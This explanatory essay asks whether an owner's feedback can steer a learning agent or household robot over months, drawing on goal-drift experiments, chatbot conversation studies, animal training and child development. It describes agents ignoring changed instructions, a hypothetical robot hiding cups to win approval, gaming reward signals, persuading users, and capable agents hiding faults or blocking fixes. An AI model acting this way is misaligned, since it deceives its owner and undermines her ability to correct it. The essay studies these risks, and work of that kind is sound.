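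*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also warns, based on argument rather than data, that a stored profile can slowly absorb outdated information and steer later choices, with no record of when or why it changed. Designers can address this risk without waiting for the data. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists systems that let old memories fade or store each piece of feedback with the circumstances in which it applies. If the robot's note about the sink were dated May and marked "no dishwasher", its owner could see in October why it was out of date.

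*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's history can outweigh its instructions, though without a human teacher. Language models managed a simulated share portfolio. For 30 steps, nearly all the newer models kept to their assigned goal of maximising profit, despite messages urging them to favour the environment. But when some of them took over from an older model that had already drifted, they continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of this experiment.

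One of their tests resembles a situation in which an owner changes her mind. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models, and Claude with extended reasoning, usually switched. The researchers edited the instructions without telling the model, which an owner would be less likely to do. Still, some agents kept following their own past behaviour after the goal had changed, even though the test had not changed their weights.

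Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

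That result, from real use, parallels the one from simulated users who rewarded bad advice. A few users later regretted what they had done. Some of them had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and said afterwards that the words weren't really theirs. If they had clicked to approve those messages at the time, the agent would have learned to write more like them.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started submitting ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal matters. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't see whether the pattern grew stronger as one person kept using the chatbot. The increase is a trend across users and doesn't show that any individual's agent drifted.

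Case reports follow some agents for longer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure, one of which is behaviour that drifts over repeated interaction. In one case, people talked an agent running a vending business into giveaways and prices of zero, and the business was broke within three weeks. Such reports show that a failure can happen but not how often, because public databases hold only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and few people would report an assistant that gradually became slightly too agreeable.

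### What a field record would need

Suppose a household robot's log shows that its owner approved 70 per cent of the actions she judged in May and 85 per cent in October. The robot may have learned what she wants, or she may have lowered her standards or stopped asking for the jobs it does badly. The robot may also have learned to hide its mistakes, for example by putting cups where she doesn't look. The log would be the same in all four cases, so another ten months of records wouldn't help identify the cause.

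The robot could help narrow down the cause by keeping a frozen copy of its May policy and using it on randomly chosen days, without telling her which. If she approves of 85 per cent of the frozen copy's actions too, then she or her requests have changed. If she still approves of 70 per cent, the robot's learning caused the rise. Companies run the equivalent test by giving different versions to two groups of users, but a single owner has to judge both versions herself. The test is imperfect because living with the new policy on Monday may affect how she judges the old one on Tuesday.

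Even a clear result would not show whether the robot had become more helpful or better at hiding cups. To find out, someone has to record what she wants separately from her button presses. In May, for example, she might write that she wants no cups outside the kitchen at bedtime, and a visitor could occasionally count them, including any behind the sofa. She should update the note whenever her wishes change and explain why. Otherwise, when the count gets worse in October, nobody will know whether the robot has drifted from her goal or her goal has changed.

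## What child-rearing and animal training can show

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a machine with a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages, and so would be fairly easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better design.

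Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and a reward would make it more likely. COACH's update rule, published 67 years later, does much the same. Turing had taught a simple child machine a few things this way, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

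Turing thought a teacher would need methods other than reward and punishment. If the pupil has no other channel, each reward or punishment gives it at most one bit of information. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". If all 26 letters are equally likely, finding each one takes at least 4.7 questions on average. A verse of 100 letters then takes about 470 questions, and the child is hit after about half of them. Turing's solution was to add an "unemotional" channel. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, and could then teach it by giving orders.

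Turing described learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher", and expected the search to have a very large number of solutions. Hiding cups behind the sofa is one of them for the cup robot. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside her pupil, so she could not look inside to see which solution it had found.

### The argument from analogy

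Children and dogs learn lasting habits from a few people, even though the feedback they get is patchy and often inconsistent. An artificial agent also changes its behaviour in response to feedback, so perhaps one person can teach it lasting habits too.

Child-rearing and animal training show that imperfect feedback can be enough for some learners. This extends to robots only if the feedback is the main reason those learners turn out well. If children turn out well largely because of traits they already have, the same feedback may fail with a robot that lacks those traits.

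Parents also apply a looser standard of success than the robot's owner, who wants her cups in a particular sink. If parents hoped their daughter would become a banker and she becomes a contented doctor, most will think they did a good job. A good upbringing is therefore better evidence that a learner can pick up broad norms than that it will converge on one person's goals.

### Animals that slid back into instinct

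Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows, shop displays and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report using food rewards to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. But some animals learned a task well and then gradually stopped doing it properly.

In one act, a pig carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank and got food after every four or five. It worked fast at first, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse, and the same problem developed in pig after pig.

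The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for trained behaviour that shifts towards what the species does naturally to get food, even when this delays or prevents the reward. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box rubbed them together for minutes instead, as if washing food. At least a fifth of the chickens that had to peck plastic capsules off a slide dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

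Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) later compared the process to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a signal for food much as it responds to food. The coin predicted food, so the pig treated it like food.

These reports are case histories. The Brelands chose their examples from a larger number of failures and give few figures on how common such failures were. They didn't give up on conditioning, although Marian Breland Bailey recalls in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that critics, at first including the psychologist B. F. Skinner, thought they had.

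The pig's drift differs from feedback gaming because it reduced the pig's reward. If the pig had taken even a leisurely half a minute per coin, it would have eaten five times as often. An algorithm that maximises only its trainer's reward would have kept carrying coins. The Brelands blamed their failures partly on the assumption that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, which is close to what Turing hoped for when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook.

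A robot has no instinct to root for food, but if its policy starts from a language model, it inherits habits from the text that the model learned to imitate. It is an open question whether those habits would return after months of an owner's training, and the Brelands' pigs suggest that an early success wouldn't settle it.

### Rewards that weaken a motive

Rewards can also damage a motive that existed before training. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) describes Lepper, Greene and Nisbett's classic 1973 experiment. Some preschool children drew pictures expecting a reward, some received a reward they hadn't expected, and some received nothing. Only the children who had expected a reward were less keen to draw afterwards. Other researchers have repeatedly replicated the finding with different tasks and rewards.

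Warneken and Tomasello looked for the same effect in toddlers in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). An adult at a desk kept dropping things, such as a pen, and reaching for them without success. Each of 36 children picked up five objects for her and got one of three responses. The children then had nine more chances to help, but she no longer responded, and an attractive musical toy was there to distract them.

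| Adult's response to the first five acts of help | How often the children helped afterwards |
|---|---|
| A toy cube, with the words "For this, you get a cube" | 53% |
| Thanks and praise | 81% |
| None | 89% |

The difference between praise and no response could easily be chance, but the children who received cubes helped significantly less than either of the other groups. Even so, only two of those 12 children stopped helping altogether. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped.

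Ulber and colleagues found a similar effect on sharing. In their first study, a puppet gave some three-year-olds small gifts for sharing marbles. Later, each child could share six stickers with the puppet. Five of the 16 children given gifts kept all the stickers, compared with one of the 16 given praise and none of the 16 given neither. A second study ruled out the explanation that the children were punishing the puppet for ending the gifts.

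The experiments included only children who already helped or shared readily. A new robot has no such motive to lose, so the experiments don't support the conclusion that an owner who presses green too often will spoil it. A Q-learning agent that counts silence as a reward of zero will gradually unlearn its cup-carrying when the presses stop, but that only returns it to where it began. By contrast, the toddlers who had received cubes ended up less helpful than those who had received nothing.

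The contrast between cubes and praise is more relevant to robots. One common explanation is that an offered reward gives children a new reason for what they are doing, while praise supports the reason they already had. Children can tell reward from praise, but an algorithm like COACH receives both as +1. The learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments that interpreted feedback as a message are more like the child.

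### Behaving well when nobody is watching

Developmental psychologists distinguish two kinds of obedience in children. A child shows *situational compliance* when she follows a rule while a parent is there to enforce it, and *committed compliance* when she takes up the rule as her own. A common test is to forbid some attractive toys, leave the room and film what the child does.

Psychologists have long linked committed compliance with warm relationships and parents who explain their rules, and situational compliance with threats and force. Much of this evidence is correlational, though, and parents also find it easier to be warm and patient with an easy-going child. Experiments on praise avoid that problem. Ulber and colleagues mention a 1980 experiment in which Grusec and Redler praised one group of children aged five to eight for giving some of their winnings to the poor, and another group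 for being helpful people. Both groups later gave more than children who had heard no praise.

Some good behaviour doesn't seem to come from parents' discipline. According to *The roots of human altruism* (2008), infants of 14 to 18 months help others without any reward, and social feedback becomes important later. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) adds that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. So people become more sensitive to an audience as they grow up, and children learn what their parents notice along with what their parents value.

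The forbidden-toy test has an equivalent for robots. Suppose a robot loses 0.2 reward for the time it takes to carry a cup to the sink, loses nothing for hiding it, and gets −1 from the owner's red press if she finds it hidden. A robot that maximises reward will take the cup to the sink only if the chance that she will look is above 20 per cent. If a hidden camera shows the robot taking the cup to the sink even when it has good reason to think she won't look, something other than the expected red press is guiding it.

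But a robot that hasn't learned to tell when its owner is looking would also pass the test. It might fail once it can tell, so she would have to repeat the test as the robot became more capable.

### Can a user's feedback steer an agent that learns from experience?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn for months or years, mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round.

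"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to training agents on what it calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. The paper favors *grounded* rewards, which come from the world, such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because she has eaten it.

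The user steers the agent through a reward that a neural network computes by combining signals from the world to suit her goal. The agent learns to maximise this reward, and the network is adjusted according to how satisfied she is. Suppose a fitness agent earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps its user takes and 1 point for every hour she sleeps. Waking her two hours early for a walk of 4,000 steps gains 4 points and loses 2, so the agent wakes her. She complains, and the network is adjusted so that an hour's sleep is worth 3 points. The walk now gains 4 points and loses 6, so the agent lets her sleep, and the new value also affects its other decisions that trade sleep for steps.

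Silver and Sutton argue that such a system can often correct a misaligned reward function step by step, before it does serious harm. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Critics of the proposal reply that the agent would learn to obtain the signals and the feedback by whatever means worked. For example, it could attach the step counter to the dog and gain 10 points for 10,000 steps without reducing anyone's sleep, so the trick would work however many points an hour of sleep is worth. Choosing among settings of the reward function doesn't help if the agent can game all of them. The agent could also game the user's satisfaction by persuading or pressuring her to report more of it.

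She will probably notice the dog, and the designer can then add a check. The critics accept that this cycle of finding and fixing faults works well today. They expect it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the fix, because the agent then has a reason to hide the fault or prevent the fix.

Earlier evidence supports part of each position. When Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid criticism by editing less, its developers noticed and changed the reward. But the users who rewarded Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot for harmful advice were satisfied, so more of their feedback would have made the chatbot worse. Feedback corrects faults that the teacher can see and dislikes. The critics' prediction about agents that plan around their teachers goes beyond these experiments and rests mainly on reasoning about more capable systems.

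The two sides also interpret childhood differently. Physics World reports that in a talk, Silver illustrated learning from experience with a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. The baby was learning how objects behave, which is a good model for learning skills. Learning what a parent wants and caring about it are different from learning skills.

The critics attribute that achievement largely to innate social drives, such as the wish to be liked and to fit in. Suppose a girl sees her father apologise to a neighbour. A learner without social drives would learn that apologies calm neighbours, and would apologise whenever calming one was useful to it. Most children also come to feel that apologising is right, especially if they admire the parent who did it. The critics would like to give agents similar drives, but concede that nobody yet knows how the brain produces the rewards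 behind them.

The toddlers' early helping fits this account but doesn't prove it, since even a 14-month-old has spent more than a year with caregivers. The argument is also about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, whereas a chatbot first learns to imitate human writing and picks up many of its behaviours that way.

### Shard theory

*Shard theory*, which a group of alignment researchers proposed in 2022, gives ordinary reward learning a larger role in forming human values. A toddler drinks some juice, the taste triggers an innate reward, and her brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it. The next time she sees the carton, she reaches for it. After many such episodes she has a collection of urges, or "shards", which different situations activate. Once she can plan, the competing urges determine which plan she follows. She ends up caring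 about juice, her mother and her friends rather than the reward signal in her brain.

If this is right, simple innate rewards and a normal childhood are enough to produce her adult values, and her genes don't have to spell them out. It would also be good news for the robot's owner, because a robot that had earned its rewards while carrying cups to the sink might come to value cups in the sink. It would judge a plan to seize the green button by the values it already had, which would give it little reason to carry out the plan. Similarly, people may refuse to try an addictive drug even though they know it would feel good.

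One objection is that the theory depends on what the innate rewards are. If they include being liked, ordinary learning can produce friendship and loyalty, but the robot's only reward is button presses. Another objection is that refusing a drug protects a person only until the first dose. A robot that explores may press its own button by accident, and the learning algorithm will then strengthen whatever led to that. Some sceptics add that people's reluctance to chase pleasant feelings may itself have evolved over many generations. A robot that learns only from its own rewards would not inherit it.

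Even if the robot forms values about cups, they may be the wrong ones, since hiding cups can also earn green presses. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt that every trained agent will pursue its reward signal, but much less reason to expect that the agent will pursue the intended goal.

Researchers could test which side is right by giving two artificial learners the same training, adding a reward for being liked to only one of them, and comparing what they do when the teacher is away. They can't run this test on children, because nobody can raise a child who has no innate drives.

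### What an artificial learner has and lacks

**Innate drives.** An artificial learner has only the drives that its designer or its earlier training gave it. With no competing instincts, it should settle more easily on whatever its owner's feedback rewards. But if it has no wish to help the owner, it has no reason to pursue her intended goal where the feedback is wrong or missing. Adding social drives might give it a reason, though a strong wish to be liked could also lead it to flatter her.

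A toddler's lies are easy to see through and her tantrums do little damage, so parents have years to correct her before she can outwit them. A robot may gain new abilities overnight through a software update, so its owner should correct as much as she can while its mistakes are still small and visible. She shouldn't assume that habits it learned when weak will last once it has better options. Unlike a parent, though, she can restore an earlier version.

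**Imitation.** Children copy the people around them, particularly those they admire. Agents built on language models have learned by imitating a vast amount of human writing, while agents that learn from rewards alone start without examples. Imitation gives language-model agents a head start on common norms, so the owner has less to teach. It doesn't help with her unusual wishes, and if the agent's old habits return, it will probably drift towards what most people want.

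Few children learn from only one or two caregivers. Grandparents, teachers and friends also react to what a child does, and may object to something the parents never notice. Turing joked that a child machine couldn't go to school because the other children would make fun of it. A robot with a single teacher can match what she wants more closely, but nobody else will correct it when it drifts in ways she doesn't notice.

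People can instruct modern agents in language, the unemotional channel that Turing wanted. An owner can say "no cups outside the kitchen at bedtime", which would take many button presses to convey. If her wishes change when she buys a dishwasher, she can tell the robot the same day. Language therefore helps the robot converge on her goals and keep up with changes in them, provided it acts on new instructions, which some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested did not. But a robot that can discuss the cups with its owner can also persuade her to like them where they are.
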